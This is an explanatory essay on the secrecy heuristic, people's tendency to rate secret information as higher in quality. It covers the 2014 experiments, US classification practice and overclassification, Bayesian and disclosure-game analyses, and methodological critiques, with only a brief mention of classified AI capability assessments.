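# The secrecy heuristic: how secrecy affects the weight given to evidence, and what this means for unpublished AI safety assessments

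## What the secrecy heuristic is

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to infer that information is of higher quality because it is secret. Psychologists have studied it mainly in foreign policy and intelligence, where people often have to decide how much to trust classified documents.

In 1995, the United States government was debating whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department wrote a paper in favor of intervening, and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote one against. Years later, after both papers had become public, researchers gave them to students at the University of Colorado Boulder. Some students read a copy of the council's memo with a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Others read the same text without the stamp and took it for a document that had always been public. Students with the stamped copy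 rated the memo higher on average, at 8 compared with 6.89 on a scale that ran up to 11, according to a New Yorker article, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013).

The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd ran that experiment and named the effect. The memo illustrates only one part of the claim in their paper, *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), which is that people rate the same information as better when they believe it is secret. They also held that people give secret information more weight in their own decisions and think better of other people's decisions when those rest on secret information. That last part matters a good deal in politics, because most citizens judge security decisions rather than make them.

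"Quality" can mean several things here. In their New York Times opinion article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the three researchers described it as accuracy and reliability, along with quality in general. These all differ from importance. A rumor that a neighboring army will attack tomorrow is important if true, but it may be very unlikely. Researchers who work with intelligence analysts have begun to measure such judgments separately. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 analysts and 175 nonexperts to rate separately how accurate, informative, trustworthy and useful a piece of information was. A person could apply the secrecy heuristic to one of these judgments and not to another.

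### Heuristic and bias

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for answering a hard question quickly by answering an easier one instead. For example, people judge how far away a hill is partly by how sharp it looks. This usually works, but in haze it consistently makes the hill seem farther away than it is. A consistent error like this, which a heuristic produces when conditions don't suit it, is called a bias.

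People who use the secrecy heuristic replace a hard question, whether a report is any good, with an easy one, whether somebody is hiding it. Travers told the New Yorker that "we have a proclivity to fall back on secrecy as an indicator of quality," and added that this only sometimes works.

Dick Heuer, a CIA veteran known for his work on the psychology of analysts, disputed the name in the comments on *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), which presented the finding on a blog about intelligence analysis. He asked what evidence there was that a classified report on an event is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's report of the same event. Kristan Wheaton, who ran the blog, replied that the experiments did not depend on that, because the readers had identical information and only the label changed. Heuer then made much the same distinction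 as the one above, that a heuristic is not necessarily right or wrong but a bias is a systematic error. He argued that anyone who calls the preference for classified information a bias therefore has to show that the unclassified information is more likely to be correct.

Heuer was right to separate the two words, but his test is too strict. Suppose that 70 percent of secret reports and 65 percent of public ones are accurate, and that readers treat the secret reports as if 90 percent were accurate. The readers are right to prefer the secret reports, but they are still biased because they overestimate the accuracy of those reports by 20 percentage points. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that favoring secret information may be a useful habit as long as secret information is more reliable, but that it will mislead people as that connection weakens, for example when officials classify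 too much.

An experiment that changes only the label on a text can therefore show that people use secrecy as a cue. Showing that this is a mistake also requires separate evidence about how well secrecy predicts quality in the world.

### What a classification mark records

In government, a classification mark is the usual sign that something is secret. American presidents have set the classification rules almost entirely by executive order, with information about nuclear weapons as the main exception (Knight First Amendment Institute, *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, September 2026). The basic text is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office, the system's supervisor, still cited as the governing authority in a September 2025 notice.

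Under the order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads, and officials with written delegation can make the initial decision to classify information. They must find that the information belongs to one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and foreign relations. They must also conclude that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is classified as "Confidential" if the expected damage is not serious, "Secret" if it is serious, and "Top Secret" if it is exceptionally grave.

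None of these conditions concerns accuracy. An informant's report may be entirely false and still deserve a Top Secret mark, because publishing it would reveal who the informant is. Readers who take "Top Secret" to mean "very reliable" are mistaking a rating of potential damage for a rating of quality. Intelligence services rate quality separately, with one rating for the reliability of the source and another for the credibility of the content. Kelly and colleagues varied these two attributes in their experiments.

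Most classification marks are also copied from other documents. People who quote or summarize classified material must carry its markings over into the new document, which is called derivative classification. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year for which the oversight office reported these figures. That is more than 800 copied marks for every new judgment about harm. A shrewd memo and a careless one will both be marked Secret if they draw on the same Secret cable.

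The mark is an unreliable record even of harm. The order tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt about the need, and it forbids them to use classification to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. In practice, officials classify more loosely than this. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reported that in October 2026 Feinberg, the deputy secretary of war, complained in a memo of "incorrect classifications" that trap data and slow the department. An Air Force notice from that August had described outdated programs, high error rates, hundreds of officials with authority to classify, and frequent overclassification, which means marking information secret when its disclosure would do little or no harm.

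The secrecy heuristic depends less on whether information is legally classified than on whether the reader believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is secret. Classified information can be public, because unauthorized publication does not remove a classification. When WikiLeaks published State Department cables, the government insisted that they were still classified, and one official complained to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Classification* that his grandmother could read them and he could not. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they don't individually. Agencies protect a great deal of unclassified material too. The label "controlled unclassified information" covers many kinds of sensitive records, and a former contractor quoted in CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold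 unclassified records from public-access laws* remembered the working rule as "when in doubt, mark it."

### Seen and unseen secret evidence

The students in Colorado could read the whole memo. This is an example of seen secret evidence, where the person judging the evidence has the full text and believes that it is, or once was, secret. The stamp is one of many cues, and the reader can weigh it against the argument, the detail and the prose.

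Unseen secret evidence is evidence that a person hears about but cannot read. For example, a minister might tell parliament that intelligence supports an air strike but must stay secret. Members of parliament then have only the claim, the minister's reputation, and the fact that something is hidden. They have to guess what the evidence contains and whether the minister has described it fairly.

In the main experiments on the secrecy heuristic, including the three from 2014, participants could see the evidence they were judging, but policy disputes often depend on evidence that people can't see. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a current example, an order that President Trump issued in June 2026. It directs US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts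 as a "covered frontier model." Outsiders who learn the verdict on a model will have to judge that verdict without seeing the test.

Results from studies in which people see the evidence may not apply when the evidence is withheld. Secrecy could have a larger effect when readers can't see the evidence, since they have nothing to correct a first impression. The effect could also be smaller or reversed, because people often become suspicious when someone refuses to show evidence. Only studies of unseen evidence can show which of these happens.

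In *Deep Secrecy*, a work of legal scholarship, Pozen (2010) calls a secret "shallow" when the public understands that officials are withholding a particular item, and "deep" when a small group of officials hides even the fact that it has a secret. Secrets can also fall anywhere between the two. The secrecy heuristic can affect how the public weighs unseen evidence only if the secret is at least partly shallow, because people must know that something is being withheld. Leaks and briefings by unnamed officials are a mixed case, in which the public learns part of the secret but gets no document and no name. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) calls this practice quasi-secrecy and argues that it can raise support for the use of force by leading people to infer that a policy is succeeding.

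Both kinds of secret evidence differ from merely private knowledge because somebody means to keep the information from others. A woman who walked home past a burst water main knows something her neighbors do not, but she would tell anyone who asked. A listener can infer nothing about a fact's worth from its being little known by accident. When somebody takes trouble to hide it, the listener can infer that at least one person thought it worth hiding, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

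### Why people might infer quality from secrecy

Travers and colleagues offered three reasons why people might come to use secrecy as a cue. One is that secret information is sometimes better, especially in strategic settings, where opponents hide what would be most useful to the other side. Officials may also be more honest behind closed doors. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that secrecy encourages candor because advisers are more willing to tell powerful people unwelcome things in private. Finally, people who have seen that secret information is better in some cases may then assume that all secret information is better.

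Richey illustrated this reason with insider trading, where a tip about a company is valuable because few investors have it. The example is a little misleading, because scarcity makes a true tip more profitable without making a doubtful tip more likely to be true. Much of the appeal of secrets comes from this kind of advantage, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

The researchers used WikiLeaks as a real-world example. As The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) retold it, people who were usually skeptical of American officials fully trusted the leaked documents, even though those same officials had written them. The secrecy heuristic may well have played a part, but a skeptic could also have reasoned that diplomats are franker in private cables than at press conferences. We can't separate these explanations using this episode, which is why the experiments hold the text constant.

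Another reason comes from ordinary life, where people keep secrets themselves and learn from gossip that what others hide tends to be interesting. In research by Michael Slepian and colleagues that Scientific American reported, respondents were keeping secrets in about 13 categories on average, including about five in which they had a secret they had told no one. Romantic and sexual secrets were the most common. Someone keeping a personal secret, such as an affair, usually knows whether it is true. This is often not the case with state secrets. An agency that conceals an agent's report about a foreign weapons program may not know whether the program exists. If people judge state secrets by their experience of personal ones, they will expect them to be more reliable than they are.

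Governments also behave as though secret information were valuable. They employ very large numbers of people to keep their own secrets and uncover those of others, and they point to successes such as the search for Osama bin Laden. The National Intelligence University (2023), which trains American intelligence officers, put the cost of security classification at $8.65 billion in 2007 and $18.39 billion in 2017. It also observed that the CIA's operations directorate, which runs spies, has at least three times the staff and budget of its analysis directorate. An outsider could reasonably conclude that governments would not spend so much to guard and gather poor information.

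This last reason is partly circular. The same publication found that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open-source information, which anyone can lawfully obtain, and that this preference sometimes makes them less accurate. If officials also use the secrecy heuristic, it partly explains their conduct, and citizens who learn from that conduct are learning from people with the same habit. Travers suggested to the New Yorker that some officials are too eager to classify documents because a classified document seems more important, and each document classified for that reason adds to the apparent evidence that secrets matter.

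The 2014 experiments varied whether people believed information was secret, so they bear on whether people infer quality from secrecy. They do not show which of the three reasons is responsible, but the reasons lead to different predictions. If people learn the rule from gossip, it should appear well outside foreign policy. If they learn it from how governments behave, it should be weaker among people who have a low opinion of their government's judgment.

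## Theory: when secrecy is a sign of quality and when it is not

A reader may be right to give a report more credit because it is secret. This depends on how often officials classify accurate reports and how often they classify inaccurate ones. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with the reader's belief before learning that the report is classified, and gives the belief the reader should hold afterwards.

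### The mark as evidence

Suppose an agency has written 1,000 reports, of which 600 are accurate. A reader who knows nothing else should give any one of them a 60 percent chance of being accurate. Suppose also that officials classify 50 percent of the accurate reports and 40 percent of the inaccurate ones. Of the 460 classified reports, 300 are then accurate and 160 are inaccurate. A reader who learns that a report is classified should therefore raise its chance of being accurate from 60 percent to about 65 percent.

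Bayes' rule reaches the same answer through odds. The odds that a report is accurate are the chance that it is accurate divided by the chance that it is not, so 60 percent becomes 60/40, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a sign is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 50/40, or 1.25. The rule is to multiply the two:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875

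Odds of 1.875 correspond to a probability of 1.875/2.875, which is 65.2 percent.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) calls a sign neutral if it doesn't change any starting belief, which happens when the likelihood ratio is 1. A sign is good news if its ratio is higher than 1 and bad news if it is lower. A classification mark isn't necessarily good news. If officials mostly classified reports from lone informants, who need protection and whose claims nobody else can confirm, the mark might well be a sign of inaccuracy.

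Overclassification pushes the ratio toward 1. If officials grow cautious and classify 90 percent of the accurate reports and 88 percent of the inaccurate ones, the ratio falls to about 1.02.

| Of 1,000 reports, 600 of them accurate | Officials classify 50% of accurate and 40% of inaccurate reports | Officials classify 90% and 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and classified | 300 | 540 |
| Inaccurate and classified | 160 | 352 |
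| Chance that a classified report is accurate | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Chance that an unclassified report is accurate | 55.6% | 55.6% |

In the cautious agency, the mark raises the probability that a report is accurate by half a percentage point. The bottom row shows that, with these numbers, a missing mark is the same mildly bad sign in both agencies, but in the cautious one it appears on only 108 reports out of 1,000. Classifying nearly everything also limits how much the mark can raise the probability. Once officials classify 88 percent of the inaccurate reports, even classifying every accurate one would raise it only to 63 percent.

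These changes are small. For a classification mark to justify raising a reader's confidence in a report's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, officials would have to classify accurate reports six times as often as inaccurate ones. A ratio that high would be surprising, because classification is based on the damage disclosure could do rather than on whether the report is accurate.

### How much officials overclassify

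Officials and critics agree that overclassification is common, but nobody has measured it well. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, traced the complaint to 1956, when a Defense Department commission called the secrecy system overloaded. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later blamed the incentives of junior staff, for whom "the rule is stamp, stamp, stamp." Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that classified information had grown significantly over 50 years, "whether properly or not," and that overclassification undermines public trust. The Pentagon memo and the Air Force notice of 2026 contain similar complaints.

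None of these people gave a rate of unnecessary classification. Aftergood (2006), who followed secrecy policy for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that the oversight office counted millions of classification decisions in its annual report but gave no way to tell how many were unnecessary. In 2025, the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory committee, was still working on how to assess overclassification, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

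The nearest thing to an error rate for classification comes from government employees who formally dispute classification marks. They brought hundreds of challenges in 2017, and agencies upheld 8 percent of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). That figure doesn't represent the whole system, partly because most of the challenges came from a few agencies. Employees also presumably challenge the marks that look worst, which would make 8 percent too high for all marks, but the agencies that issued the marks have reasons to defend them, which would make it too low.

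Another test is whether harm follows when officials release old secrets. In late 2026 a House task force reviewed the newly released files on the assassination of President Kennedy. It found "no evidence" that the releases had harmed the United States and rejected the CIA's earlier warnings that they would, according to JFK Facts' *Congress Releases Report on Status of JFK Assassination Files* (2026). JFK Facts is not an independent source here, because its founder helped write the task force's report. Since the files concern a killing in 1963, the finding suggests that agencies keep secrets too long, not that they classify them needlessly in the first place.

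The evidence indicates that officials often classify by default, so they mark good and bad reports alike. The American system is therefore probably closer to the cautious agency than to the selective one, though no one can say how close. Even a perfect count of needless secrecy marks would not supply the two percentages in the table, because both true and false reports can be marked needlessly.

### Readers who know the content and the source

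So far we have assumed that the reader knows only whether a report carries a mark. Real readers usually know more, and this knowledge can make the mark useless as a sign of quality.

Suppose that half of the agency's 1,000 reports come from a strong source, which is right 80 percent of the time, and half from a weak one, which is right 40 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is still 60 percent. Officials classify 58 percent of the strong source's reports and 34 percent of the weak source's because the strong source needs more protection, without considering whether each report is true. The classified pile then contains 300 accurate and 160 inaccurate reports, the same as the selective agency's in the table. A reader who knows only that a report is classified should still raise their estimate that it is accurate from 60 percent to 65 percent.

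A reader who knows the source should ignore the classified mark. The strong source's reports are accurate 80 percent of the time, whether they are classified (232 of 290) or not. The mark was informative only because it was evidence of which source wrote the report. A reader who starts from the source's record of 80 percent and then raises the estimate to about 83 percent because of the mark has counted the same evidence twice.

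The same reasoning applies to content. If officials classify a report because it describes a missile site, a reader who can see that it does learns nothing more from the classification. For an informed reader, the right likelihood ratio compares how often true and false reports with the same content and source are classified, and it will usually be close to 1.

A classification mark can still be a sign of evidence that the text leaves out. An official may have classified a short summary because an intercepted phone call confirms it, even if the summary doesn't mention the call. A high classification on an unsigned memo may indicate that its author had access to cables that an outside expert lacked. The less a document discloses about the sources of its claims, the more reasonable it is to draw inferences from its classification.

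### What public scrutiny adds

Publication exposes a report to people who want to prove it wrong. Suppose the agency publishes all 1,000 of its reports, of which 600 are true and 400 false, and critics expose half of the false ones. The 800 surviving reports include all 600 true ones, so a surviving report has a 75 percent chance of being accurate. Survival has a likelihood ratio of 2, because a true report is twice as likely to survive as a false one. This makes it much stronger evidence than the selective agency's mark, which has a ratio of 1.25.

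Scrutiny can make public reports more accurate than secret ones, even if they were less accurate when written. In the selective agency, 55.6 percent of unclassified reports are true at first, compared with 65.2 percent of classified ones. If critics then expose half of the false unclassified reports, 300 true and 120 false ones remain, so 71.4 percent of those left are true.

This depends on critics having examined the document. A public document that nobody has read has not been tested, and neither has a news story published an hour ago. Critics also make mistakes. If they wrongly discredit a tenth of the true reports as well, the share of surviving reports that are true falls from 75 percent to about 73. Secret reports get some scrutiny from colleagues and rival agencies. If these insiders caught half of the false ones, secrecy would not be a disadvantage in this respect, but insiders are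 fewer than the public and often have less reason to embarrass the author.

### Candor and access

The best argument for secret information is that secrecy changes what people are willing to write and what governments are able to learn.

In *The Blessings of Secrecy*, published in War on the Rocks, the intelligence scholar Joshua Rovner argued that secrecy makes advisers franker. He added that it makes leaders more willing to accept unwelcome news, because the news can't hurt them politically. If everyone expects an intelligence estimate to become public, leaders have a reason to press for a convenient one, and analysts with strong policy views have a reason to slant it. In open testimony in 2019, intelligence chiefs contradicted President Trump's statements on Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Islamic State. The next day he tweeted that perhaps they should go back to school. By the following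 year, some officials reportedly wanted to drop the public part of the annual briefing.

Rovner thought that dropping it would go too far, but acknowledged the argument from people who favor openness that secrecy shelters mediocre officials and hides their blunders. As Moynihan put it, "Secrecy is for losers." Secrecy also does not always make advice more candid. A secret memo is hidden from voters and journalists, but not from the author's boss. An analyst who fears the boss more than the press has as much reason to shade a secret memo as a public one, and fewer outsiders will notice. Candid advisers can also be wrong, because candor improves honesty more than knowledge. Even if candor raised the accuracy of private advice from 60 percent to 70, a large gain, the advice would still fall short of the 75 percent for public reports that had survived criticism.

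A stronger argument, at least for some questions, is that secret sources can have access to facts that public sources don't. Every state tries to hide some of what it does, has, lacks and plans (Lowenthal, 2011). If a foreign general gives an order in a closed room, newspapers can only guess at it, so even a mediocre intercept may be better evidence. This advantage is greatest for concrete, concealed facts, such as where a missile is or what a minister told an ally. It is smaller for questions such as whether a government will fall, which may depend on things that no one knows.

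Lowenthal added that collection is often incomplete or inconclusive. The CIA itself has published the argument that even clandestine reporting on Iraq gave only superficial information about weapons programs. An opponent who knows spies are listening can also feed them lies. We have to look at forecasting records and past cases to tell whether access makes secret information more accurate on balance.

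### Heuer's objection

These calculations help to settle the dispute between Heuer and Wheaton in the comments on Richey's post. In terms of Bayes' rule, Heuer's test would find a bias only if the mark were evidence of lower quality, with a ratio below 1. That is too strict, because readers in the selective agency who treat a ratio of 1.25 as if it were 6 give the mark too much weight, even though it is some evidence of higher quality.

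Wheaton's reply does not fully answer Heuer either, because a label can carry information even when the text is identical. The commenter who warned about officials classifying too much gave a better answer, which was to define a bias by its potential for error and not by how often it leads to one. The commenter noted that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who founded the study of heuristics and biases, thought heuristics usually work well. The commenter added that the worst biases may be those that normally give the right answer, because people are least prepared for them to fail. Since the mark would look the same, an analyst who learned to trust it in a selective agency could keep the habit long after the agency had become a cautious one.

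Comparing the weight people give the mark with the weight it deserves can show that a particular preference is mistaken. The last commenter held that no bias is good or bad in itself and that only applying it thoughtlessly is wrong. That is too generous, because it leaves no way to show such a mistake.

Heuer's demand for evidence from outside the laboratory still applies to readers who know little about a report, but it matters less for those who already know the report's content and its source's record. For them, a secrecy marking should add almost no information, so trusting the report much more because of it is an error even if classified reports are generally more reliable than newspapers. How far Heuer's criticism applies to an experiment therefore depends on how much the participants knew about the source.

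### Evidence that the audience cannot see

When a government cites evidence that it won't show, the audience has to interpret that choice. Economists study this as a disclosure problem, in which one party chooses whether to reveal its evidence and the other draws conclusions from the choice.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller announces "at least six," a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by announcing "at least seven." If the seller stays silent, the buyer concludes the box is empty. Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld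 is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

The same logic would apply to ministers who claim to have evidence for an air strike, if they were free to publish it. Suppose the strength of their evidence is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If every minister kept the evidence secret, the public would assume the average, 5, so ministers with evidence stronger than 5 would gain by publishing. The rest would then average 2.5, so those above 2.5 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only ministers with evidence of strength 0 had no reason to publish.

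Unraveling happens only if the audience knows that the sender has evidence and can verify what it receives, disclosure costs nothing, and the sender gains when the audience thinks better of it. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, list two well-known ways in which it fails. If disclosure is costly, senders with middling evidence don't find it worthwhile. If the sender may have no evidence at all, the audience can't be sure that a silent sender is hiding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, addresses the related question of why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not hurt the business. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and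 buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unraveling also fails more generally when people can't prove that they lack evidence.

A legal duty of secrecy breaks the cost condition most directly. A minister with superb evidence from a spy and a minister with a baseless rumor may both have to stay silent, so silence no longer separates them. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, offer a model that fits this case. The sender has evidence of value *x* and faces a disclosure cost *c* that the audience can't observe. If *P* is the value that the audience assigns to silence, the sender discloses only when *x* − *c* is at least *P*. A rational audience sets *P* equal to the average value among those who stay silent:

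*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

A binding duty of secrecy acts like an infinite cost of publishing, and freedom to publish acts like a cost of zero. Suppose the duty binds a share *q* of the ministers, regardless of how strong their evidence is. The silent ministers are then those bound by the duty, whose evidence averages 5, and the free ministers with evidence weaker than *P*, whose evidence averages *P*/2. Setting *P* equal to the average for all silent ministers gives (1 − *q*)*P*²/20 + *qP* = 5*q*.

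If the duty binds no one, silence is worth 0, as in Grossman's model. If it binds a tenth of ministers, silence is worth about 2.4, and if it binds half, about 4.1. If it binds them all, silence is worth 5, the same as the average before anyone spoke. Silence is therefore neutral news at best, so these models don't support thinking better of evidence because it is hidden.

In practice, the duty of secrecy constrains some officials less than others. Senior officials can often declassify what they want to use. A government that publishes intelligence whenever it is persuasive has shown that it can accept some harm from disclosure, so its silence at other times deserves more suspicion. Agencies also don't fear losing customers, as sellers do. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* makes this point about government computer systems, where agencies have little market reason to disclose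 security information and can readily classify it.

Suspicion of secrecy can also go too far. During the 1990s, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq, partly, according to Rovner, because he feared that openness would reveal information that put his own safety at risk. The obstruction made American officials more suspicious and strengthened the case for removing him. They took concealment as a bad sign, as a buyer does when a seller stays silent about a product's quality, although Saddam had a strong reason to conceal that had little to do with what the inspectors were looking for.

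A minister who says only that the evidence is strong tells the public little more than one who stays silent. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Releasing a few selected items helps more, though less than it seems to. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts. The salesman presents the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one presented. If a government declassifies three of 50 intercepts, the public should likewise assume that none of the other 47 is stronger than the weakest of the three, unless the three were chosen for some reason other than their strength.

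## The original three experiments

Travers and colleagues published their three experiments in Political Psychology in February 2014. Participants in the first had only one favorable and one unfavorable fact about each of several foreign politicians, while participants in the other two could read whole government memos. This difference matters for Heuer's objection because people who have little to go on besides a secrecy label have more reason to rely on it.

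### Experiment 1: recommending foreign politicians

The researchers recruited 97 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played a State Department adviser and considered four foreign politicians running for office. A politician might, for example, have handled a border dispute well but also appear to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the unfavorable facts were classified and the favorable ones were widely available to the public. They told the others the reverse. Participants then rated whether the United States should support each campaign, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

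According to the New Yorker's *how secrecy can distort data*, the average rating was 3.01 when the favorable fact was secret and 2.53 when the unfavorable one was. Participants were neutral in the first case and leaned slightly against support in the second. The gap of 0.48 is 12 percent of the scale's range.

We can't tell from this gap alone how much extra weight people gave to the secret facts. Let *G* be the number of points by which a public favorable fact raises the rating, and *B* the number by which a public unfavorable fact lowers it. If secrecy multiplies the effect of either fact by *k*, the difference between the two groups is

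(*kG* − *B*) − (*G* − *kB*) = (*k* − 1)(*G* + *B*) = 0.48

If *G* and *B* add up to 2 points, *k* is 1.24, so a secret fact counts for 24 percent more than a public one. If they add up to 1 point, it counts for 48 percent more. To find out which total is closer to the truth, researchers would need to measure how strongly the same facts influence people when neither is secret.

Such a comparison would also show whether participants gave more weight to the secret fact, less to the public one, or both. The design that the New Yorker described can't show this, because one fact was always secret and the other always public. An adviser could have good reasons for either, without thinking that the secret fact is more likely to be true. If voters already know that a politician is a crook and support him anyway, the scandal may do little further damage, while a hidden scandal could come out later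 and embarrass the United States.

The first experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy affects recommendations, but weaker evidence that people infer quality from secrecy. Still, asking participants for a recommendation instead of a rating of the information probably made it harder for them to guess the hypothesis.

### Experiment 2: two memos about fighter jets

In the second experiment, 56 Colorado undergraduates judged the quality of the Belarus and Peru memos directly. Each student read both memos, but only one had a "declassified" stamp, and the researchers chose at random which one. This way, if one memo was better written, its advantage would cancel out in the comparison between stamped and unstamped memos.

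The ratings of 8 and 6.89 given earlier are for the council's memo alone. For the two memos together, Richey reported an average of 7.46 when they were secret and 6.93 when they were public, a difference of only 0.53. In its summary, the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, quoted a sentence from the paper that also compares the averages for secret and public information.

If the two groups of students were the same size and the figure of 8 is exact, we can work out the missing ratings for the State Department's memo:

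| | Council memo | State Department memo | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the stamp on the council memo | 8.00 | 6.97 | 7.49 |
| Students who saw the stamp on the State Department memo | 6.89 | 6.92 | 6.91 |

The stamp seems to have raised the rating of the council's memo by 1.11 points and had no effect on the State Department's. This may be because students expected the president's security staff to have better secrets than diplomats do.

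The table fits another explanation just as well. The students in the top row gave ratings 0.58 points higher overall. If that group happened to contain more generous raters, the stamp may have raised the ratings of both memos by 0.53 points. The group's generosity would then have added to the stamp's effect on the council's memo (0.53 + 0.58 = 1.11) and cancelled it out on the State Department's (0.53 − 0.58 = −0.05). With about 28 students in each group, a chance difference of 0.58 points would not be unusual.

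The second explanation is why the half-point figure is better. It comes from comparing the two ratings each student gave, so it does not depend on whether one group was more generous. The gap between 8 and 6.89, which the New Yorker reported, probably makes the effect look about twice as large as it was.

### How small half a point is

On a scale from 1 to 11, a difference of 0.53 is about 5 percent of the range. The averages would differ by this much if 53 of every 100 students gave the secret memo one extra point and the other 47 ignored the stamp.

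The figure is also uncertain. A commenter on Richey's post gave its p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the stamp had no effect, as 0.24. The commenter also wrote that the result was significant at the 0.05 level and narrowly missed the 0.01 level. A p-value of 0.24 is too high for either claim to be true, so it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.024.

If the p-value of 0.024 is right and came from an ordinary comparison of each student's two ratings, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.99 points. The true effect of the stamp on students like these could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about a full point.

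The same calculation gives a standardized effect of about 0.31, meaning that the average difference was 31 percent of the standard deviation of the students' individual differences. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 62 percent of the students would have favored the stamped memo, compared with 50 percent if the stamp had no effect. The researchers wrote in The New York Times that most people in the study thought the "classified" document was more accurate and better reasoned, which is consistent with these figures, though "most" may have been only about six in ten.

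### Experiment 3: judging a decision by its evidence

The third experiment tested whether secrecy also improves people's opinion of a decision. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013), a post on Schneier's security blog, reprinted the researchers' newspaper account of it. Participants read a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan, and the researchers explained that the council had used the information to make decisions. They told some participants that the memo had been secret and for the council's exclusive use, and that the government had recently declassified it under the Freedom of Information Act. They told the others that it had always been public.

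Participants who thought the memo had been secret rated it as more useful, important and accurate. They also judged the council's actions to be more prudent and wise. This result is more convincing than Experiment 2's because each participant saw only one memo, so nobody could guess the purpose of the study by comparing a stamped document with an unstamped one.

The commenter on Richey's post also reported a correlation of .41 between judged information quality and judged decision quality, with a p-value of 0.003. The commenter did not name the experiment, but only the third asked about the quality of decisions. If this was a simple correlation, these figures imply that only about 50 people took part, so the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about .15 to .62.

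A correlation of .41 means that differences in how people rated the memo account for about 17 percent of the variation in how they rated the decision. This fits the idea that secrecy makes the memo look better, which makes the decision look better. But people who rate everything generously would also produce a correlation, even if their opinion of the memo did not influence their opinion of the decision. Ruling this out would require an experiment that changed the quality of the memo directly, for example by adding obvious errors to some copies.

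Even if the correlation were entirely causal, raising a memo's rating by half a standard deviation would raise the decision's rating by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### What else the label could mean

Commenters on Schneier's post suggested other explanations. Stephen Morley wrote that he too would place more trust in a document that had been secret, because documents for the public are subject to "PR management." Another commenter, Justin, argued that the results could equally show distrust of what the government tells the public, rather than extra trust in secrets.

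The design has a serious gap because no group read the memo without any information about secrecy. The label "always public" is not neutral, especially on a National Security Council memo. Such memos are normally internal advice, so a reader who learns that one was public from the start may suspect that officials wrote it to defend a policy. If a group given no label had rated the memo the same as the "secret" group did, that would suggest the public label explained the difference in ratings.

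Nicholas Weaver, also commenting on the post, pointed out that someone writing a secret document can use every source available for a public one, as well as secret sources. This argument from access gives participants a reasonable basis for preferring the secret memo when they couldn't check its claims. It's less persuasive for a memo's reasoning, which readers can judge for themselves.

Secrecy can also be a sign of importance or seniority. The account participants heard in Experiment 3 combined several cues, since a document for the council's exclusive use sounds as though powerful people read it. Ratings of usefulness, importance and accuracy rose together, as we would expect if participants formed one favorable impression and applied it to every question. They may have first decided that the memo was important and then rated it as accurate. The researchers could have tested this by giving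 some participants a public memo with an equally impressive readership, such as one that the president had asked for and read. If that memo's ratings had risen as much, secrecy itself would have added little.

### Whether the participants made a mistake

None of the three experiments had a correct answer to check participants' judgments against. The 1995 memos recommended opposite policies, and there is no agreement on whether the United States should have stopped the sale. So we can't say that the students who preferred the stamped memo were further from the truth than those who didn't.

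The New Yorker article said that, logically, the classification had nothing to do with the quality of the information. That was true in the experiment, because the researchers assigned the labels at random. But the participants didn't know this, so they had to rely on their beliefs about secret documents in general. In the example of the selective agency, a classification mark justified raising the probability that a report was accurate from 60 to 65 percent. A quality rating isn't a probability, so the two can't be compared exactly, but a shift of 5 percent of the rating scale isn't obviously excessive.

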